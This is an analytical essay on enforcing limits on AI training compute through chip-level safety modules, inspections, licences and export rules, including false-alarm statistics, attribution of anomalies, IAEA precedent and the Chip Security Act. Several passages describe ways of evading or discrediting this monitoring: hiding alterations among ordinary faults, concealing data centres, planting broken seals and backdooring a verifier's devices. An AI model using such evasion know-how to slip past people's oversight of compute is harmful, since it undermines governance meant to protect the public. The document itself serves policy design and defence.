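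These positions conflict less than they seem. Ansari's standard suits slow harms that require many devices, while the weight module responds to a fast harm that requires only one. O'Gara and colleagues also call for protection against attackers as capable as states, but for chips that will run only with a licence. Because a licence is a promise about future use, by Petrie and Aarne's reasoning it too needs more than tamper-evidence.

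### The case for and against automatic disablement

A chip that disables itself when someone breaks into it does not depend on inspectors, courts or diplomats. The intruder immediately loses the hardware, worth about $61 million for 2,048 accelerators at $30,000 each, and can't use it to train anything. Against an overt adversary, self-disabling may be the only protection that does not require force.

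The right response to tampering depends on the harm it is meant to prevent. Petrie and Aarne would prevent theft by having the device erase its data and keys. If it did so by mistake, the owner could replace it or have its maker restore it. Erasing the keys is not enough to enforce a limit, because a chip that can no longer sign reports may still be able to compute. One remedy is to encrypt something the chip can't run without, such as its firmware, so that losing the key stops the chip. But a state would need only one unencrypted copy, which a single disloyal employee of the manufacturer could supply. Petrie and Aarne therefore also consider physically destroying part of the circuit.

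Mistakes are correspondingly expensive. If each device triggered falsely once every 100 years on average, the data centre would lose 100 accelerators a year, worth $3 million. That might be tolerable, but a single event that triggered many devices would be much worse. An earthquake, or a cooling failure that every sensor registered as an attack, could destroy $300 million of hardware within hours. Customers would suffer too, since some accelerators might be running services for hospitals or banks.

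An outside saboteur could set off the protection by imitating the signs of a break-in, without having to defeat it. Petrie and Aarne also consider subtler sabotage, in which a state that helped design the system plants a weakness that causes unpredictable errors and slows a rival's research. They compare this to Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges.

Ansari thinks that states which import chips will resist remote disablement, because it would give the few countries that produce chips, above all the United States, power over everyone else's infrastructure. The IAEA has no comparable power. It works with the consent of its members and can't shut down a reactor remotely. A mechanism that responds only to a break-in mostly avoids this objection. A compromise would require several governments to approve any remote disablement, but Ansari found no detailed design for this.

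Expiring licences are a milder response, which CNAS suggests for cases where an owner refuses a required check. If the regulator finds altered modules, it can decline to renew the licences, and if it is mistaken, the company loses some working time rather than its hardware. A 56-day training run would fit within a three-month licence, so a limit on training would need licences of a few weeks at most. Expiry will not affect an intruder who has already disabled the licence check.

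Koopmanschap and Barten's last resort is cruder. If all the chips are in monitored buildings, someone can cut the power to a whole building from a single point. This destroys nothing and requires no special hardware, but it works only while the regulator's inspectors can reach the switch, and a state that has expelled them will keep the power on.

Permanent disablement seems hard to justify as a protection for the training limit in the example data centre, where a domestic regulator faces a company that cannot expel it. Frequent inspections, short licences and the power switch would provide most of the same protection at less risk. Erasing keys is easier to defend, at least in the modules, because a stolen key can cause immediate harm and a false alarm does little damage. The balance is different between rival states, because a promise that either side can openly abandon at any time may not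 reassure the other much.

### Chips that nobody inspects

All these measures apply only to chips that the regulator knows about. Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks: stopping violations at monitored sites, bringing newly made chips under monitoring, and finding hidden ones. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as violations come to require less computing. They write that if it fails, the system monitors "only the compute that actors choose to show".

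Satellites can reliably find data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 NVIDIA H100 accelerators, because the cooling equipment looks out of place on a building of that size. At 1,000 accelerators, the cooling units resemble those on a hotel or supermarket. A hundred accelerators fit in a 12-metre container with nothing unusual on the outside. These figures assume that the owner is not trying to hide the site. If the owner is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 accelerators, although they think the larger ones would be difficult to conceal. The 10,000 figure comes from a single open study, and intelligence agencies may do better.

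The research group Epoch AI traced the owners of 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips. Researchers could probably trace many of the rest with further work, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for, enough for 100 data centres the size of the one in the example.

Hidden chips also affect the deterrence calculation. A company that can either alter registered modules or buy unregistered accelerators will choose whichever is less likely to be discovered, so *e* is the lower of the two chances of detection. Once inspections of the registered modules are good enough to deter large-scale tampering, the regulator may gain more from tracking chips as they leave the factory than from sealing the registered ones more tightly. Scher and Thiergart also prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, because few companies can make the chips.

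## What evidence must establish before anyone can act on it

A regulator that tracks every chip and inspects often will find many anomalies, and most will have innocent causes. Before the regulator fines a company, or one state accuses another of breaking a treaty, somebody has to show whether the anomaly is evidence of a violation.

### From a trace to an accusation

If module 4,117 reports 5540 at start-up instead of the approved value 8937, the mismatch shows only that something changed. Each further claim about the change needs more evidence than the one before it.

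| Claim | What investigators must rule out | Evidence that could help |
|---|---|---|
| Something changed | A misreading, or an outdated baseline | A repeat measurement, the event log |
| A person changed it | Wear, faults, random memory errors | Tool marks, or a settings file that no fault could have written |
| A particular person or organisation did it | Everyone else who had access | Signatures on updates, door records, camera footage, witnesses |
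| It mattered for safety | Changes that were harmless or that the rules allowed | Tests of the altered module, power readings from the period |

An accusation that the company deliberately removed the limit needs all four claims, so it can't be more certain than the weakest of them. Suppose investigators are 95% sure that something changed. If it did, they are 90% sure that a person was responsible, and if so, 70% sure that the person acted for the company. Given all that, they are 80% sure that the change weakened the limit. The accusation then has a probability of 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 48%.

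The regulator can make some decisions without proving the whole accusation. A single confirmed mismatch is enough to take one module and its accelerator out of service until someone has examined them, because the company's loss is small and recoverable. If a test shows that the limit no longer works, the regulator can demand an immediate repair without knowing who was responsible, which it needs to establish only if it wants to punish them.

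### 120 false alarms and two real ones

Suppose each of the 10,000 modules has a 0.1% chance per month of setting off a false alarm. That gives 10,000 × 0.001 × 12 = 120 false alarms a year. Suppose also that someone really does alter two modules a year, and that the checks notice each alteration with a probability of 90%, which gives 1.8 real alarms. The share of alarms that are real is

1.8 / (1.8 + 120) ≈ 1.5%.

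An inspector who accused the company after every alarm would be wrong more than 98% of the time, even though a false alarm from any one module is rare.

Meta's Llama 3 training run suggests that 0.1% is not a pessimistic assumption. At its rate of unexpected hardware failures, 10,000 accelerators would have nearly 1,400 failures a year. If one in twelve disturbed a safety module enough to set off an alarm, there would be about 115 false alarms a year. The comparison is rough, because a small module may be more reliable than an accelerator under full load. But there would still be enough real breakdowns for someone to pass off two alterations as breakdowns too.

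A follow-up check considerably increases the share of alarms that are real. Suppose the regulator measures each suspect module again with separate equipment, and this clears 95% of the false alarms but also wrongly clears 5% of the real ones. On average, six false alarms and 1.71 real ones remain, so about 22% are now real. Another check of the same quality would raise the share to 84%, and the regulator would still catch an average of 1.6 of the two alterations. The checks have to fail for different reasons, because reading the same faulty sensor three times adds almost nothing.

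Large-scale tampering is much easier to tell from ordinary faults. The regulator would expect ten false alarms in a normal month. If the company altered 500 modules in one month, there would be about 450 more alarms, which independent faults would practically never produce. A defective firmware update or a cooling failure could, because it would affect many modules at once, but such a cause should be easy to find. The low share of real alarms is therefore mainly a problem for detecting tampering on a small scale, such as to steal a model or run a small training job.

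### Deniability

Cankaya calls the difficulty of explaining an anomaly the attribution problem. A hash mismatch does not show whether the cause was a covert attempt at evasion, a cosmic ray that flipped a bit, or checking software that misjudged an unusual case. A cheat who knows that others will accept a malfunction as an excuse has less to fear from detection. But if the verifier treats every technical fault as a deliberate violation, false accusations will soon destroy the agreement. As a warning, Cankaya cites the overconfident assessment of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction before the 2003 invasion.

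Cankaya recommends that engineers test the system beforehand to learn which false positives are typical and what causes them. The prover and verifier should also agree on a procedure in which disclosure and investigation increase in stages until both can attribute an anomaly to error or malice. Cankaya doesn't specify the stages, and asks readers how a procedure could satisfy both sides and what it could borrow from the verification of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

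In the data centre, the company might first have a week to explain an anomaly and replace the module. If that explanation failed, it would hand over the maintenance records and footage for that server. Next it would have to show what the accelerator had been running, and finally both sides would take the module apart in a laboratory. Most false alarms would end at the first stage, so the company would rarely have to reveal anything sensitive.

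Some investigations will probably not end in attribution, although Cankaya wants all of them to. For example, investigators may never find out what happened to a burned module. The rules therefore need a default outcome for unresolved cases. One option is to allow a set number of unexplained anomalies each year. If investigators normally fail to explain six a year, the rules might allow 12. An honest company whose faults were independent would exceed 12 in fewer than 1% of years, so exceeding that number could trigger a full audit without anyone having to prove malice. A dishonest company could still hide a few alterations within the allowance, though too few for a very large training job.

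### How nuclear inspectors handle an anomaly

The IAEA follows a similar procedure. It distinguishes discrepancies, such as two records that disagree, from anomalies, which are unusual conditions that could indicate diversion or that prevent the agency from ruling it out. Signs of tampering with its seals or cameras can count as an anomaly.

Inspectors first check for ordinary explanations by questioning the operator, comparing records with camera images and, if necessary, measuring the material again. If that doesn't settle the matter, the agency raises it with the government and can request a special inspection, which goes beyond the places and information that routine inspections cover. The director general reports serious cases to the 35-state Board of Governors, which can demand that the state correct the problem and can report the case to the UN Security Council.

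Under the International Atomic Energy Agency's standard safeguards agreement, its board may report a state to the Security Council without proving that the state diverted nuclear material. The board need only find that the agency cannot verify that no diversion took place, after giving the state a reasonable opportunity to reassure it. A state therefore gains much less from deniability, because it can't escape the procedure just by keeping the cause of an anomaly uncertain. A regulator of AI hardware would do well to adopt the same rule.

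The procedure can take months or years. In 1992, samples indicated that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. The International Atomic Energy Agency asked for a special inspection in February 1993, North Korea refused, and the agency's board reported it to the Security Council on 1 April. Iran's undeclared enrichment plant at Natanz became public in August 2002, but the board did not formally find Iran in non-compliance until September 2005, and the first UN sanctions followed in December 2006. The four years and four months between disclosure and sanctions were long enough to repeat DeepSeek's 56-day training run 28 times.

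### Planted evidence

Breaking a rival's seal to discredit them is much easier than opening a seal and hiding the damage. Designers work hard to make broken seals difficult to restore, but they rarely try to make seals difficult to break, and the best tamper-evident devices are often deliberately fragile. A broken seal is therefore only weak evidence that the owner opened the module, even though an intact seal can be strong evidence that nobody did.

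Several people might have a reason to plant such evidence. A competitor could bribe a cleaner to cut the seals on 50 modules just before an inspection, hoping the regulator would close the building for a month. A dismissed technician might do it for revenge. Under a treaty, an inspector working for the other side could damage a seal to give that side an excuse to withdraw. The company could also cut its own seal after a visit and accuse the inspector, so the possibility of planting gives a guilty company another excuse.

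The condition of the module behind the seal is more informative. Someone who only wants to embarrass the company doesn't need to change the firmware, and probably lacks the means. If the seal on module 4,117 is missing but the module still has its private key, its approved firmware and an unbroken record that agrees with the power readings, sabotage or an accident is more likely than an attempt to escape the limit. A clever saboteur would alter the module as well, but that requires more skill and leaves more traces.

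The size of the penalty matters too. If every broken seal cost the company $10 million, a competitor could cost it $500 million by cutting 50 seals. It is safer to have a broken seal trigger an examination, and to reserve large fines for evidence that the company altered the module or used it in breach of the rules.

### A certificate of cheating

Cryptographers have studied the problem of planted evidence in a digital setting. In *Calling out Cheaters* (2012), Asharov and Orlandi pointed out a weakness in Aumann and Lindell's idea that the risk of being caught deters a covert adversary. If Alice cheats in a joint computation and Bob catches her, he can't convince a judge, because he could have invented the exchange to ruin her reputation. Asharov and Orlandi were particularly concerned about a powerful company cheating an ordinary citizen, whom nobody would believe without proof.

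They therefore proposed covert security with public verifiability. When an honest party detects cheating, a procedure called Blame extracts a certificate from that party's view of the exchange. Anyone can run a second procedure, Judgement, on the certificate, which returns either the cheat's identity or "none" if the certificate is invalid. The definition has three main requirements:

- whenever an honest party detects cheating, the certificate must identify the cheat;
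- nobody can produce a certificate that incriminates an honest party;
- the certificate reveals nothing about the honest party's private data.

Each party has to register a public key in advance, since otherwise a certificate of cheating could not identify the cheater. Asharov and Orlandi show that signing every message is not enough. A cheater who can answer only one of two possible questions can break off the exchange if Bob asks the other one, leaving him with a suspicion but no signed proof. A certificate made from the raw messages could also reveal Bob's secrets when he published it. In some protocols, a dishonest accuser could even produce a false decryption key that made an innocent party's signed message look like cheating.

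Their remedy for the broken-off exchange is "signed oblivious transfer". The prover supplies answers to both questions, and the verifier receives only the answer to the question he picks, signed by the prover. The prover doesn't learn which question he picked, so she must decide whether to cheat before she knows if he will catch her. The signature also covers his choice of question. Otherwise, she could give the same good answer to both questions, and the signed exchange would look correct to a judge.

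A public certificate should deter more strongly because the cheat loses her reputation with everyone, not just one partner. Suppose cheating gains her $10 million, and she would lose $10 million if only Bob knew but $40 million if the public knew. To meet the deterrence condition, Bob would have to catch her more than 50% of the time without a certificate but only more than 20% of the time with one. The public loss is an assumption, and a state indifferent to its reputation would lose little in either case.

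### What carries over to physical evidence

Signed records can serve as evidence almost as they are, because anyone can check that two conflicting records were signed with the same key. But the company has to sign them as well as the module, because the module's signature identifies only a device. The company could still claim that somebody stole its key. A contract can deal with most such claims by making the company responsible for everything signed with the key until it reports the theft.

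It is harder to stop a company from breaking off an inspection. The inspector can't hide her choice of module, because the staff can see which rack she walks towards. The practical substitute is to count a refused inspection as a failed one. But the regulator then has to prove the refusal, and the company may say the inspector never arrived. A signed appointment and an independent witness would help.

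Protecting innocent parties carries over least well to physical evidence. Nobody can forge a sound digital signature without the key, but anyone can scratch a seal, and a photograph of the scratch will convince only those who trust the photographer. The company and regulator can at best narrow the possibilities. At each visit, both could sign a photograph of every seal the inspector examined, so they could date any later damage to the period between two visits. Each side could keep its own footage, and neither would open a suspect module unless the other was present.

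Anti-doping testing is a useful precedent. Officials divide an athlete's sample into two bottles, and if the first tests positive, the athlete may watch the laboratory open the second. A safety module can't be divided this way, but both sides can copy its memory and keep the same high-resolution images of its circuits, with hashes to show that neither has changed its copy. A court would have to weigh this evidence as it weighs fingerprints, without the near-certainty of a cryptographic proof.

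### Suspecting the verifier

The company also has reasons to fear the regulator. An inspector who walks through the building may learn its layout and who the company's customers are, and a monitoring device on the network could copy the company's models. The fear is stronger between states, and it has some basis in history. American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used United Nations weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military.

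Cankaya assumes the worst case, in which the verifier is a hostile government working with all its domestic companies to steal the prover's model weights, code and training data. The verifier's equipment could send secrets out over the optical fibre that carries its legitimate reports, or leak them through a physical signal that crosses the site boundary. The verifier could also recruit inspectors and guards as spies.

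The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that mandatory security mechanisms in American chips could give attackers new ways in. NVIDIA raised a similar objection to off-switches. Seals and fixed optical splitters avoid this risk because they have no software.

Petrie and colleagues propose publishing the flexHEG's design. But a published design doesn't prove that the installed device matches it, so Cankaya would have the prover treat any chip from the verifier's country as untrusted, even after an inspection.

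The company could use Aumann and Lindell's spot check on the regulator. It would ask for ten monitoring devices, take apart nine chosen at random, and install the tenth. If the regulator had put a backdoor in only one device, it would have a 90% chance of being caught, provided that the company's engineers could recognise the backdoor. Engineers who couldn't recognise it would find nothing wrong with the nine they took apart, even though all ten might contain it.

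Joint inspection offers some protection against tampering by the people involved. In Cankaya's system, the prover may require teams of inspectors from diverse backgrounds, who watch one another. Both sides also check that the verifier's sensors behave as specified. This makes it harder to plant a bug or break a seal unseen, but the inspectors are no more independent than the governments that appoint them. Working together also teaches each side how the other looks for tampering, which would help anyone planning to evade detection later.

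Another answer is to limit what the verifier receives. In Cankaya's system, the verifier gets hashes and a verdict in an agreed format, while confidential data never leaves the facility, even in encrypted form. This works well as long as the verdict is "compliant". But after an anomaly, the verifier needs more detail to distinguish a fault from a violation, and each further stage of disclosure exposes more of the prover's secrets. A company that refuses the last stage may be hiding a forbidden training job or protecting a legitimate product. An independent laboratory could examine the material and report only its conclusion, if both sides can find one they trust.

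### The Chip Security Act

American lawmakers have had to decide when a chip exporter should report an anomaly. The Chip Security Act, a bill that would require location checks on exported AI chips, has become weaker on tampering since its first version. The version senators introduced in May 2025 would have required exporters to report credible information that a chip had "been subjected to tampering or an attempt at tampering", including efforts to disable, spoof or circumvent its security mechanisms.

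The Chip Security Act passed its first House committee on 26 March 2026 (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026). The vote was 42 to 0, according to wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*. In June the bill's sponsor, Bill Huizenga, proposed adding a revised text (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026) to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes.

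The June text lets the Commerce Department decide whether to require reporting. The department's final rule "may include" a requirement to tell its export-control bureau whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not gone to a forbidden destination, including cases with evidence of tampering. Any such requirement would have to allow reasonable time to verify or repair the mechanism. That is sensible because mechanisms can raise false alarms. If a million exported chips each had a 0.1% chance of a false alarm per month, immediate reporting would send the bureau 12,000 false reports a year. But the grace period would give a smuggler time to move the chips.

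The text also does not direct the department to require an off-switch, or a location check that needs physical changes to the hardware, and the requirements do not apply to chips inside the United States. Breaking the rules would violate existing export-control law, so the penalties would fall on those with duties under the rules, who may not be the people who tampered with the chip.

Within two years, the department would also have to study ways to prevent tampering and estimate what it would cost someone to defeat them at scale. Any stricter mechanisms that followed from the study could take up to two more years, so if Congress passed the text at the end of 2026, they might not be required until the end of 2030.

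Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, criticises these deadlines, which are longer than in the 2025 version, and the provision for "periodic" inspections. Rehman, who disclaims any legal experience, was writing about the March text, but the June text uses the same word. Rehman wants inspections at random or at very short notice, and points out that they are optional. Newsroom America reports that the act would accept statements by companies or location signals from the chips instead. A company's statement that all its chips are accounted for is much weaker evidence than a surprise inspection, although the June text accepts such statements only from American-based companies, their subsidiaries, and others that the department considers reliable.

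The bill was close to a vote in early December 2026 but was not yet law. In July, China had objected to the plan to put the act and two other chip measures into the defence bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). On 3 December, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee endorsed a set of chip measures for the bill (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). On 8 December, a senior House Republican released the bill's text, which is more than 4,000 pages long and includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips. The House could vote on it that week (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*). Shepardson and Freifeld's report does not mention whether the requirements include a duty to report tampering.

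### Evidence without an agreed consequence

Proof of tampering may seem pointless if nobody has agreed on what the consequences should be. Under the deterrence condition, a company that expects no penalty will cheat whenever it expects to gain, no matter how likely the regulator is to notice.

But evidence of tampering can have consequences besides penalties. The regulator can repair the module and stop relying on its records. Customers may leave, insurers may raise their prices, and another state may unilaterally cancel its own concessions. An honest company can also use intact modules as evidence against a false accusation, whether or not the law provides for a penalty.

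The 1992 samples from North Korea gave other governments a stronger reason to negotiate, but they could not make the resulting freeze on plutonium production last. The Security Council responded to the board's report in May 1993 by asking North Korea to reconsider, and imposed no sanctions. Still, the discovery helped bring about negotiations, and a 1994 agreement froze the country's plutonium production for about eight years. North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006.

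Without an agreed consequence, governments that already want a confrontation can treat an ambiguous anomaly as proof of tampering, and those that want to avoid one can dismiss it as a fault. An agreement should therefore limit the response as well as guarantee one. For the data centre, the company and regulator might agree in advance that an unexplained anomaly suspends one accelerator's licence, that more than 12 in a year lead to a full audit at the company's expense, and that only proof of deliberate tampering leads to a fine.
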